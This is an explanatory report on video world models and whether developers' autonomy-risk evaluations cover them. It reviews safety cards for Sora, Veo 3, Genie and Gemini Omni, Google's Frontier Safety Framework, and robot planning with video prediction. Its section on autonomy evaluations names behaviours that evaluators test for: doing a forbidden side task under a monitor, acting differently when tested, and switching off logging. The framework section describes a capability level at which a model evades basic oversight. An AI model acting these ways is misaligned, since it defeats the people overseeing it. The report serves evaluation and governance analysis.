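# Do Video World Models Belong in Evaluations of Agentic and Autonomy Risk?

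## What are video world models, and what do autonomy evaluations measure?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. A video world model makes these predictions as video frames, or is built from a model first trained to predict video. Video generators, which are closely related, produce clips from text, images or other video and are best known for film effects and deepfakes. Robotics groups and AI companies now use both kinds of model to help machines plan and to train and test them.

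The companies that build the most capable AI systems check them for autonomy risk, which is the risk that AI systems acting over long periods without effective human control will cause severe harm, including by speeding up AI development. The companies mostly exclude video models from these checks, reasoning that such models only output video. Whether that exclusion makes sense depends on what video models compute and what the checks measure.

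*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), traces the idea of a world model to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality and try out actions in it before acting. Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview with the two leads of the company's Genie world models, credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term among AI developers. The leads explain that a language model predicts the next word, while a world model predicts what happens next, given what an agent does.

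### How a video generator becomes a world model

Raw video holds too many pixels to generate directly, so a generator works on a version compressed by a network called an autoencoder. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on more efficient video generation, describes a common setting in which the autoencoder shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four, so each position in the compressed version (the "latent") covers 256 positions in the original. The generator cuts the latent into patches and passes them to a transformer, the kind of network also used in language models. During training, the transformer receives latents of real video with random noise mixed in and learns to remove the noise. To make a new clip, it starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, guided by the text prompt. The autoencoder then turns the result back into pixels.

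Many video generators remove noise from all the frames of a clip together, so the last frame can influence the first. This is fine for a film clip but rules out interaction, because the ending exists before anyone can act. According to *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), ordinary video models lack both causality, which requires each frame to depend only on earlier ones, and controllability through actions.

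*WorldPack* (2025) describes the conversion. The model first switches to predicting only the next latent frame from the most recent few. It then becomes action-conditioned, which means it also takes the current action, such as a key press or a motor command, as input, so that different actions yield different next frames. Feeding each predicted frame back in as input for the next one produces a rollout, which can continue for as long as someone supplies actions. Training is harder on web video because it carries no record of the actions behind it. The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026) notes that the original Genie worked around this by inferring a set of actions from unlabelled video.

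According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, generating video frame by frame is generally harder than generating a whole video because each frame is fed back into the model and its small errors accumulate. Genie 3 ran at 24 frames per second and kept its worlds largely consistent for a few minutes. Google previewed its successor, Genie 4, on October 27, 2026, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*. Genie 4 simulates people far more convincingly, but supports only around a minute of continuous interaction, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page.

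### Predicting and choosing

An action-conditioned world model estimates

p(next observation | past observations, past and present actions)

where p stands for probability and the upright bar means "given". An observation is whatever reaches the agent from the world, here a camera frame. A policy, the function that maps what an agent observes to what it does next, estimates something else:

p(action | observations, goal)

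An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal and acts on their results, so every agent contains some kind of policy.

A robot gripper is beside a cup near the edge of a table. A world model that receives the camera frame and the command "move right 5 centimetres, then close" produces frames of the fingers closing round the cup. If the command is "sweep right 20 centimetres", it produces frames of the cup going over the edge. The model does not rank a held cup above a broken one. A policy with the goal "lift the cup" would output the first command. If the goal were "clear the table, breakages allowed", the policy might well output the second. The world model's predictions for the two commands would not change, because the goal is not one of its inputs.

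DeepMind tried this division of labour with SIMA, its agent for 3D virtual settings. SIMA received the goals and sent navigation actions to Genie 3. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Genie 3, like any other environment, "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates the future from the agent's actions.

The distinction is less clear for an ordinary text-to-video model. A prompt such as "the gripper lifts the cup" describes a goal, and the model generates a video of the gripper succeeding, with only the motor commands missing. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, show how closely these functions are related. They start from the joint probability of future observations and actions, given the current observation and an instruction. Summing over every possible observation leaves a policy. Summing over every possible action leaves a video generator, which they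 call a passive world model. The table adds two other ways of querying the same joint probability.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Current observation, instruction | Actions |
| Passive world model (video generator) | Current observation, instruction | Future observations |
| Controllable world model | Current observation, actions | Future observations |
| Inverse dynamics model | Observations before and after | The actions in between |

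Hou and colleagues present the joint probability as an ideal, and a real generator has learned only part of it, mostly from video without recorded actions. Still, the relationship explains how a model that outputs no actions can contain much of what a robot controller needs.

Genie 4 combines a frame generator with Gemini, Google's family of language models. According to the DeepMind post that Deutscher quotes, Gemini "breaks down goals into a sequence of steps", checks incoming frames to see whether each step succeeded, and adapts the plan when the user intervenes. So the product as a whole keeps track of goals, at least inside its own simulation, even if the frame generator does not. An assessor would get a different answer depending on whether they examined the whole product or only the frame generator.

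A world model does not have to produce video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. Parts of each clip were hidden, and the model learned to predict an abstract summary of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. The summary can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The team then used less than 62 hours of robot footage to train an action-conditioned version, V-JEPA 2-AC, and used it to make robot arms in two labs pick up and place objects. *World Models* (2026), another survey, calls this approach "predictive" and video generators "generative". A testing rule that applied only to models with video output would skip V-JEPA 2-AC, although a robot can use it for the same job as a video generator.

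### Sorting by output and sorting by use

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who also heads the startup World Labs, proposed a division of the field in June 2026. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) begins with the loop found in textbooks on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). An agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, meaning the full facts about every object and its motion, and the agent receives a partial observation of that state. Li sorts world models by the piece of this loop that they output:

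- A renderer outputs observations, in the form of pixels for human eyes. What counts is whether they look right.
- A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry and physics that people and programs can compute on.
- A planner outputs actions, given an observation and a goal. In the terms above, it is a policy or contains one.

Text-to-video systems are renderers. Li also puts Genie 3 in this group, even though it responds to a user in real time. The three groups overlap, and Li expects them to merge because they all draw on the same knowledge of geometry and physics. The knowledge that lets a model draw a cup correctly from every side should also help it predict what a push will do to the cup and work out how a hand could lift it. Li argues that simulators are the most consequential of the three, but this view calls for some caution because Li heads a company that is building one. Hou and colleagues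 would not count a pure renderer as a world model, however plausible its video, because they require a world model's predictions to change with the robot's actions in a way that supports decisions.

The safety survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) instead distinguishes three modes of use, based on what another system does with the predictions.

In planning with a model, a search procedure uses the world model to compare candidate action sequences, so the model runs every time the robot makes a decision. For the cup, the model predicts the results of the grasp and the sweep, and the search procedure picks the one that scores better against the goal.

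In learning from imagination, a new policy trains on rollouts generated by a world model. It might, for example, attempt thousands of grasps on cups simulated by the model. After training, the policy may never query the world model again, but it can retain any biases in the rollouts.

The last mode is model-mediated evaluation, in which the world model simulates test situations or ranks the behaviour of other systems without issuing any actions itself. For example, someone could use it to check whether a finished controller drops cups before letting it handle real ones. Wang and colleagues add that such a test is of little use unless the evaluating model is sufficiently independent of the system under test and simulates the conditions that matter.

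The same world model can serve in all three modes with no change to its weights or output format. Its category under Li's sorting is therefore fairly stable, while its category under Wang and colleagues' scheme depends on who is using it and for what. An assessor who picks tests by output and one who picks them by use can therefore disagree about whether the same video model needs an autonomy test at all.

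### What autonomy evaluations test

Autonomy evaluations were first designed for language models. The evaluator connects a model to a program that passes the model's text to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and returns the results. The evaluator then gives the model a task and leaves it to work on its own.

Much of the testing consists of long software tasks, such as tracing a fault through a large codebase or building a working program from a specification. Evaluators often report the result as a time horizon, the task length, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Other tests cover AI research tasks, such as training a small network to reach a target score, speeding up the code that trains another, or reproducing a published result. These tests address the worry that a system able to do AI researchers' work could advance development faster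 than people can check it. Evaluators also test whether the model can complete a forbidden side task while a monitor watches, whether it behaves differently when it sees signs that it is being tested, and whether it switches off logging that gets in its way.

Developers use the results in frontier safety frameworks, their published rules for testing their most capable models for severe risks and responding to what they find. A framework sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which it requires further safeguards. A hypothetical threshold might be "can do most of a junior AI researcher's work unaided". The developer would test each new model against it, ideally with some margin, since users may later get more out of the model than the testers did. The developer could release a model clearly below the threshold with the usual protections. A model that reached it might need tighter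 security around its weights and closer monitoring, or its release might have to wait until those were in place.

A video generator would score close to zero on all of these tests because it cannot write code or issue commands, and therefore cannot start the tasks. That score is accurate for the generator by itself, but the tests do not measure its uplift, which is how much better a robot or language-model agent performs with the generator's help than with the best available alternative.

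### Agentic ability, autonomy and physical action

Arguments about video models often conflate three properties. Agentic ability is skill at choosing and carrying out steps towards a goal. Autonomy is the extent to which a system works without a person checking or approving those steps, and it depends on both the system and the people who deploy it. Physical action means that the system's outputs move things in the world, as in the robots, drones and self-driving vehicles that Zhang and colleagues call embodied AI.

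Physical action, agentic ability and autonomy need not occur together. A welding robot on a fixed program can work all night in an empty building with almost no agentic ability. A coding agent that must ask permission before every command has plenty of agentic ability but little autonomy. Removing the permission step increases its autonomy without changing its weights. Developers built autonomy evaluations for systems like this coding agent, which moves nothing physical.

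A link to robots therefore does not by itself make a video model relevant to autonomy risk. A robot that stacks cups under supervision might crush someone's hand, which is a serious safety problem but not an autonomy risk. A video model also can't be ruled out just because it takes no actions itself, since it may contribute to a system that already has a policy and a goal.

Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish the objects of regulation. They write that governance of foundation models has often centred on content, and governance of agents on the authority to act. World models add a further object, the validity of the learned environment, because an inaccurate world can look convincing and every system trained in it inherits its errors. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Russell Wald, who co-wrote the brief, argues that evaluation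 should become more rigorous the closer a system gets to safety-critical decisions or physical action. That seems right for preventing accidents, but it is a weaker guide to autonomy risk, where the system of concern may be software with no body that learned some of its skills in a generated world.

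## How have developers assessed video models for autonomy risk so far?

When developers release a model, they usually publish a safety document, which OpenAI calls a system card and Google calls a model card. The document lists the tests the company ran, the weaknesses it found and the safeguards it added. In the documents for video models, developers either report that they tested for autonomy risk and found it low, declare it out of scope and give a reason, or don't mention it. The last case is the hardest to interpret, because a company can run a test without publishing it.

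### OpenAI's Sora models

OpenAI released its video generator Sora to the public in December 2024. The *Sora System Card* (2024) discusses the model under OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which then tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI reported no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in cybersecurity, CBRN or autonomy. It reasoned that such risks come mainly from models that operate computers, apply scientific knowledge or make decisions on their own, abilities that were "currently beyond Sora's scope as a video-generation tool".

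OpenAI described no autonomy test to support its statement of "no evidence". Its own evaluations covered nudity, deceptive election content, self-harm and violence. It also hired outside testers in nine countries, who examined more than 15,000 generations, looking for prohibited content and ways around the filters. Nothing in the card suggests that anyone tested whether connecting Sora to an agent improved the agent. The card therefore belongs with the documents that declare autonomy out of scope. The word "currently" implies that the exclusion could end, but OpenAI didn't say what would end it.

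In the card's product overview, OpenAI described Sora as a foundation for models that understand and simulate the real world. It expected this ability to be an important milestone towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A model can have no autonomy and still be a step towards highly autonomous systems. But OpenAI applied its framework to what Sora could do at release, so the risk assessment did not cover Sora's contribution to later systems.

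The use of such models by agents was already a near-term prospect when OpenAI published the card. Five days earlier, Google DeepMind (2024) had presented Genie 2, which turns a single image into a playable 3D world, as a tool "for training and evaluating embodied agents".

Sora 2 followed on September 30, 2025. OpenAI's launch post, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), said that when a basketball player missed a shot in an earlier model's video, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway, because the model distorted the physics to match the prompt. In Sora 2, according to the post, the ball bounces off the backboard. OpenAI called the ability to model failure as well as success extremely important for a world simulator. This ability matters more for agents than for film-making, since an agent that practised in a world where every shot went in would learn nothing about aiming. The Sora team ended the post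 by predicting that general-purpose world simulators and robotic agents would "fundamentally reshape society", and described Sora 2 as significant progress towards that goal.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published the same day, again mentions progress towards simulating the physical world, but every risk it assesses concerns content or the people using the app. OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through the model, and its filters caught between 95.1% (violence and gore) and 99.7% (self-harm) of the unsafe output. The card contains no autonomy assessment and no reference to the Preparedness Framework. It also omits OpenAI's 2024 argument that autonomy lay outside a video tool's scope, so it counts as silent on autonomy.

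A change in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may partly explain the silence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists Version 2 of the framework, adopted in April 2025, as OpenAI's policy. Version 2 tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for. OpenAI also removed persuasion, the only tracked category in which it had seen a potential risk from Sora. By the time of Sora 2, OpenAI may have concluded that it had nothing left to report. That would be a reasonable reading of its own rules, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reached that conclusion or never considered the question.

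In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, website and API. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, Sora was using a lot of computing power when OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus. A spokesperson told Axios that the research team would continue with "world simulation research to advance robotics". The product became unavailable on April 26, according to a notice OpenAI added to the launch post.

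The closure reversed the balance of uses assumed in the two system cards. Public video-making, the source of nearly all the risks OpenAI had tested for, ended. Work on simulators for robots, which OpenAI had mentioned only as a hope for the future, became the team's stated purpose. The 2024 exclusion rested on Sora being a video-generation tool, reasoning that would be hard to extend to a successor built to help robots act. OpenAI published both Sora cards to accompany public releases, so a simulator that stays inside a robotics programme might never have one.

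### Google's Veo, Omni and Genie models

Google DeepMind tested its video generator Veo 3 for risks of this kind. The technical report, *Veo*, has a section on dangerous capabilities that covers self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity. For example, the team tested whether someone could use Veo 3 to make video tutorials on basic cybersecurity skills, viral content that would earn money, or training data for harmful robotics applications.

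These are unusual questions to ask about a video generator. In a language-model evaluation, raising money is typically one step in a test of whether the model could pay for computers to run copies of itself. Veo 3 cannot open a bank account, so the team asked what its videos would be worth to a person who can. The robotics example is even closer to the concern about downstream use, because the harm would come from another machine trained on Veo's output.

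The team found little evidence of risk in these domains because Veo 3 was poor at generating text, which many kinds of misuse require, and was prone to small hallucinations that marked its videos as clearly fake. Its videos also tended to be cinematic, with frequent cuts and dramatic camera angles, which made it difficult to produce realistic coercive videos. The only capability the team thought worth noting was making fairly good deepfakes, and even these were worse than those made with dedicated tools.

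This explanation is persuasive about why Veo 3 would make a bad tutorial or a bad blackmail video, but less so about robotics. Frequent cuts would spoil a clip for a robot that needs to watch one continuous movement. But garbled lettering on a cereal box need not matter to a robot learning to lift the box, nor need it matter that a person can easily spot the fake. The robot needs to see hands and objects move realistically, and the team did not report whether they do. It also did not name a robot, give the number of trials or report a comparison with other sources of training data. The finding deserves some weight because the team had full access to the model, but nobody outside could repeat the test or tell how close the result was.

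In the same report, Google DeepMind lists among Veo's benefits that video generation can accelerate robotics research by supplying synthetic data, which seems to conflict with this finding. Both claims could be true if the benefit was a forecast and the test measured Veo 3 as it stood in May 2025. Otherwise, Google DeepMind would need to explain how the same data could be good enough to help robotics and too poor to help a harmful robot. The shorter public summary, Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), omits the robotics test. It reports little evidence of self-replication, tool-use and cybersecurity risks, and mentions robotics only as a field that could benefit.

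A year later Google released Gemini Omni Flash, which combines its video generation with Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) describes two main areas of content safety: deliberate misuse, and harmful output in response to an innocent request. The card again lists robotics as a field that synthetic video could help. It has no section on dangerous capabilities and no results for autonomy, tool use or self-replication. It links to Google DeepMind's frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, but does not apply that report's findings to Omni Flash.

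Google handles its text models differently. The card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a small language model, has a separate section called "Frontier Safety Assessment". Google wrote there that the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had reached none of the framework's capability levels in testing, and that the new model had no meaningful new capabilities. This reasoning is explicit enough for readers to dispute. A similar argument might well cover Omni Flash, given how much that model draws on Gemini, but Google did not make it in the May card. The Omni Flash card is therefore less informative about frontier safety than the Veo 3 card.

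The Omni models also no longer output only video. Google Cloud's developer page, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview*, describes a model that returns text alongside video. Text output does not make a model an agent, but it would let an evaluator at least start a standard autonomy test, which nobody could do with Sora. Google revised the Omni Flash card on August 27, 2026, and Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, also lists a card for Omni 1.2 Flash, updated on November 5. The finding that the Omni Flash card does not address autonomy risk applies to the May version.

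The index has no entry for any Genie model. The main public document on Genie 3 is its August 2025 announcement. In it, Parker-Holder and Fruchter called world models a stepping stone to AGI because they let agents train in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". They also expected developers to use Genie 3 to evaluate agents and look for their weaknesses. They wrote that the model's open-ended and real-time capabilities created new challenges for safety, but they did not name the challenges or report any tests. In response, Google restricted access to a small group of academics and creators while it learned more about the risks.

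Google has since relaxed that safeguard. On January 29, 2026, it opened a prototype based on Genie 3 to US subscribers of AI Ultra, one of its paid plans (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). Eligible AI Ultra subscribers gained access to Genie 4 on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Wider consumer access may add little to autonomy risk, since consumers are exploring invented landscapes rather than training robots. Still, the Genie models are the ones in this group that Google most openly builds for agents, and they have no model card.

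| Model | Document | Autonomy risk | Value to robots or agents, according to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | System card, December 2024 | Declared out of scope | Foundation for models that simulate the real world |
| Veo 3 | Technical report and model card, May 2025 | Tested and found low | Synthetic data for robotics |
| Genie 3 | Announcement, August 2025 | Silent | Training and testing agents |
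| Sora 2 | System card, September 2025 | Silent | Progress towards world simulators and robotic agents |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Model card, May 2026 | Silent | Synthetic data for robotics |

The entries in the last column come from what the developers themselves said about why the models matter. The Veo 3 report is the only one in which a developer also treated one of these entries as a possible source of harm. Two companies are a narrow sample. METR counted twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, and a company such as Nvidia, which offers its Cosmos world models to robot makers, may approach the question differently from one that started with film clips.

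### What Google's framework requires

Google's rules help to explain this uneven record. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. It requires the company to assess a new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases to small groups. The glossary defines frontier models as models trained on a large data set that show significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinctive tasks and have high-impact capabilities. Their "agentic and reasoning-based general capabilities" must also come near or exceed those of Google's other models.

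Genie 4 would probably meet the first part of this definition, though its generality is debatable. Its frame generator alone would fail on agentic and reasoning ability. On a plain reading, then, Google has no duty to fully assess a pure video model. Omni Flash is harder to classify because it has a Gemini component.

Google DeepMind "may" still apply a preliminary check to models that are not on the frontier, to find out whether they need the full assessment. The check considers a model's provenance, size and modality (the kind of data it handles), along with its scores on general capability benchmarks. These are not very promising signals for a video model. OpenAI ruled Sora out because of its modality. And if the benchmarks consist mainly of questions and coding problems, a video generator could become much better at simulating robot hands without scoring any higher. The Veo 3 tests, which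 Google ran almost a year before this version appeared, show that the company can assess a video model's dangerous capabilities. Google has not disclosed whether it has used the optional check on Genie or Omni.

In the full assessment, evaluators try to add scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. They do this to measure "systems that will likely be produced with the model". For a world model, those systems would include robots and agents that plan with it or train inside it. Taken literally, the provision allows Google to assess a video model by what it enables. But evaluators add scaffolding only after Google has selected a model for these tests, and a video model may never be selected. Evaluators also choose the scaffolding to suit threats that the framework already recognises.

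Those threats fall into four categories: CBRN, cyber attack, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for machine-learning research and misalignment (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). Autonomy risk belongs mostly to the combined category, for which Google DeepMind set three capability levels.

The lowest level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it can reason about means and ends well enough to understand its deployment and evade basic oversight, to the point that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. A frame generator has no such reasoning to measure. The highest level requires a model to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost, which a video model could not do either.

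The level between them depends instead on how a model has been used. A model reaches it if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially from its historical rate as a result. The form of the model's output doesn't matter, so a world model could in principle qualify if its generated worlds let researchers train much more capable agents in a fraction of the time. The bar is very high, and none of the documents discussed here contains evidence that a video model is near it. Google would be well placed to notice if one reached it, because it can judge this level partly from the pace of its own research rather than from evaluations alone.

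Google DeepMind wrote that it expects such acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows rather than from a single model. It argued that each model's weights would then contribute less to the overall effect, which weakens the case for very costly security around them. This reasoning makes sense if a thief would need the whole system to benefit, but less so for a world model that another developer could add to its own system.

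For weapons and cyber attacks, the framework measures how much a model helps people compared with having no generative AI. It does not measure how much one model helps another, except through the overall pace of AI progress. It also has no category for physical action by robots. Google DeepMind has committed to looking for further areas of severe risk, so it could add either to a later version. Its model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, updated in September 2026, refers to the April version as the latest.

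An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement but criticised its continued reliance on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. This criticism applies especially to video models. Google has promised to assess its frontier language models, so outsiders can at least ask for the results, but they do not know whether it assessed Genie at all.

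### How the cards for robot models compare

Video models take no actions, but that may not fully explain why developers have left them out of autonomy tests. Google DeepMind's robot model Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 does act. It takes an instruction, camera images and readings of the robot's own position, and outputs motor commands, so it is a policy in the full sense. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), published in July, reports safety tests of collision rates, quality of motion and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but no assessment under the Frontier Safety Framework.

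The model is much more capable than its predecessor. After training on the Dexmate robot, which was new to both versions, it succeeded in up to 75.6% of attempts, compared with 33.3% for the earlier model. Leaving it out of autonomy tests still seems defensible, because it might cause a physical accident but is not going to run an AI laboratory. Google designed it to run on the robot's own hardware, evaluated it mainly on standing two-armed robots, and gave it only to selected testers.

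A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, does the reasoning for a robot. It interprets the scene, directs tools and other models, and judges whether a task has succeeded, all through text output. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model improved on tests of following physical safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In one trial, it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and had it resume work once the area was clear. Google also introduced a benchmark that tests whether models that direct a robot controller enforce safety constraints, recognise impossible tasks and ask a human when something is unclear. Asking for clarification is somewhat relevant to autonomy because it keeps a person involved in the decision, although the aim here is to prevent accidents.

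Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits use in safety-critical work such as healthcare and transport. It contains no frontier assessment and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the underlying language model, for its limitations and much other information. Examining the language model for autonomy risk is sensible because it supplies most of the planning ability, but this leaves open whether the extra training in physical reasoning changed the result.

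Google seems to decide which models to test for autonomy based on their general reasoning ability, as its framework's glossary would suggest, and not simply on whether they can act. Text models routinely receive a published autonomy test, while a robot controller that moves heavy objects can go without one. OpenAI's 2024 argument about Sora was narrower and was based on what the product did.

Output type also shapes the robot cards in another way. Google DeepMind wrote that On-Device 2 inherently minimises the usual content risks because it produces physical actions and no text. OpenAI similarly wrote that Sora, which produced only video, was outside the scope of autonomy. Each description was fair for the single model it covered, but a robot controller built on a video generator would combine the two types of model. If assessors tested the parts as these cards do, they would check the generator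 for harmful content and the controller for collisions, but no test would measure how much more the controller could do because of the generator.

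## How does an agent use video prediction to plan?

A video model can add to a robot's abilities most directly through planning at run time, when a program uses the model to compare candidate actions before each move. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of four main uses of video models in robotics, alongside data generation, reinforcement learning and policy testing. Planning requires a goal, a way to propose actions, a predictor and a way to score the predictions. The video model has to supply only the predictor, and a person, a language model or a few lines of code can supply the rest.

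### The planning loop

Engineers call the standard method model-predictive control. It works as follows:

1. The robot's camera records the scene.
2. The planner proposes a set of action sequences, each a few moves long.
3. The world model rolls each sequence forward.
4. A scoring function compares each predicted outcome with the goal.
5. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence.
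6. The loop starts again with a new camera frame.

Throwing away the rest of the plan keeps prediction errors from piling up. If the cup slides 2 centimetres further than the model predicted, the next round of planning starts from the cup's actual position.

The planner cannot try every possible sequence. A typical arm command has seven numbers (three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper), so a sequence of five commands has 35. Many planners narrow the search with the cross-entropy method:

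1. Give each of the 35 numbers its own bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Draw a batch of sequences at random from these curves.
3. Roll each sequence forward in the world model and score the result.
4. Keep the best few sequences and discard the others.
5. Reset the mean and variance of each curve to match the sequences kept.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the final means as the plan.

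Suppose the cup is 10 centimetres to the gripper's right. In the first round, the sideways moves scatter around zero, and the best 20 might average 6 centimetres to the right. In the second round, the moves scatter more tightly around 6, and the best of them might average 9. The procedure works without any concept of a cup, as long as the predictions are good and the score falls as the gripper gets closer.

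Planning this way is slow because it takes so many predictions. With 200 sequences of 5 actions, each round takes 1,000 one-step predictions, and three rounds take 3,000. The robot repeats this for every move, so a 30-move task needs 90,000 predictions. If the world model made predictions one at a time and each took a hundredth of a second, the robot would wait 30 seconds before each move. At one second per prediction, it would wait 50 minutes.

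More hardware helps because the 200 sequences are independent and can run in parallel. But the five steps of each rollout must run in order, and so must the three rounds, so planning takes at least 15 consecutive predictions. A robot that moves twice a second would have about 33 milliseconds for each. Planners can meet this time limit with a faster predictor or with fewer, better candidates, and researchers have tried both.

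### Planning without drawing the video

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC is fast because it predicts abstract summaries of video frames instead of pixels. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder, which produces these summaries, and added a predictor with 300 million parameters. They trained the predictor on footage of a remotely controlled Franka robot arm, including both failed and successful attempts. The footage had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt worked, so the predictor could learn how the arm's movements change a scene but not which changes anyone wanted.

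The goal comes from a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where s is the arm's current position, z is the encoded camera frame, P is the predicted encoding after T actions, z_goal is the encoded photograph, and the double bars add up the absolute differences. The photograph enters only the score, not the predictor.

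Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two labs absent from the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that outputs actions directly, and with a version of Nvidia's Cosmos video generator that they had adapted to take robot actions. The table gives success rates in the second lab, where they ran all three systems. Each manipulation figure comes from 10 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos | Octo |
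|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Pick up and place a box | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes | no search |

Ten trials is a small sample. V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, probably because of noise or the extra goal images described below. The difference between 80% and zero is less likely to be due to chance.

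The difference in speed per prediction is even larger than the difference in planning time. Both planners ran ten rounds and looked one action ahead on a single graphics card, but V-JEPA 2-AC scored 800 candidates per round and Cosmos only 80. Each prediction therefore took about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 with Cosmos. Planning a pick-and-place run of 18 actions would take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 with Cosmos. Cosmos may have been at a disadvantage, since Meta's team adapted it and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it. Still, generating every pixel was a serious handicap for a planner in 2025.

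People did much of the long-range planning in these tests. For pick-and-place, they gave the system three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the object in place. The program switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

A better predictor might not have made the photographs unnecessary. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested the effect of perfect prediction on simulated robot-arm tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. The planner predicted the result of each candidate plan five steps ahead and scored it by how close it came to a target. When the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, replaced the learned world model, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps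 away to twenty. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%.

The score was the weak part because, when the target is far beyond the end of a rollout, good and bad candidates finish at similar distances from it. Some good moves, such as positioning the gripper before a grasp, even increase the distance temporarily. Given only a picture of the finished task, planning with the learned model succeeded in 30% of episodes. Rolling forward 30 steps instead of five raised this to 52% but required six times the computation. Subgoals five steps ahead raised it to 76%, but the team took them from an expert's run of the same episode, so a robot facing a new task would need another source of subgoals.

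### Fewer and better candidates

A planner can also make fewer predictions by starting from a trained policy's proposals instead of random actions. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from Nvidia and Stanford, describes a robot policy made by fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter Cosmos video model. The policy can output actions directly, without search. In planning mode, it proposes several action sequences, and a second copy of the model predicts the camera images that would follow each one and estimates its chance of eventual success. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest estimate.

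The team fine-tuned the second copy on 648 recorded robot runs because the model's original training on successful demonstrations had included few examples of failure. Without this extra training, it might predict a firm grip on a bag's slider when the gripper was about to lose it. To make the estimates more stable, the team sampled three predicted futures for each proposal and five values for each future. On two difficult real tasks, putting sweets in a bowl and putting one in a zip-lock bag, planning raised the policy's average score by 12.5 points. A variant that estimated success directly from the action, without predicting images, did less well. Each decision took about five seconds and covered two seconds of movement, which is acceptable for packing sweets but too slow for catching a moving object.

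*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) reports a larger gain from having a general-purpose language model propose actions. Gemini 3.0 Flash suggests steps based on the scene, such as "move", "grasp" and "release", with positions, and a simple controller converts them into arm commands. A video world model then generates a video of what would happen. Gemini uses the video to correct large mistakes, for example by raising the gripper if the video shows it hitting the rim of a basket. Finally, the planner tries a small grid of nearby positions in the world model, and Gemini ranks the resulting videos.

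On a real arm with two new can-placing tasks, the system succeeded in 65% of 40 trials. An otherwise identical planner, with the same Gemini model but no video predictions, succeeded in 10%. Two leading policies that output actions directly scored zero, but they learn by copying successful demonstrations, and there were none for these tasks. The comparison with the planner that lacked video is much more informative because it was designed to isolate what the predictions add. In simulation, the system succeeded 78% of the time on new tasks, against 40% without video predictions, and 82% against 38% when objects had moved from their usual places.

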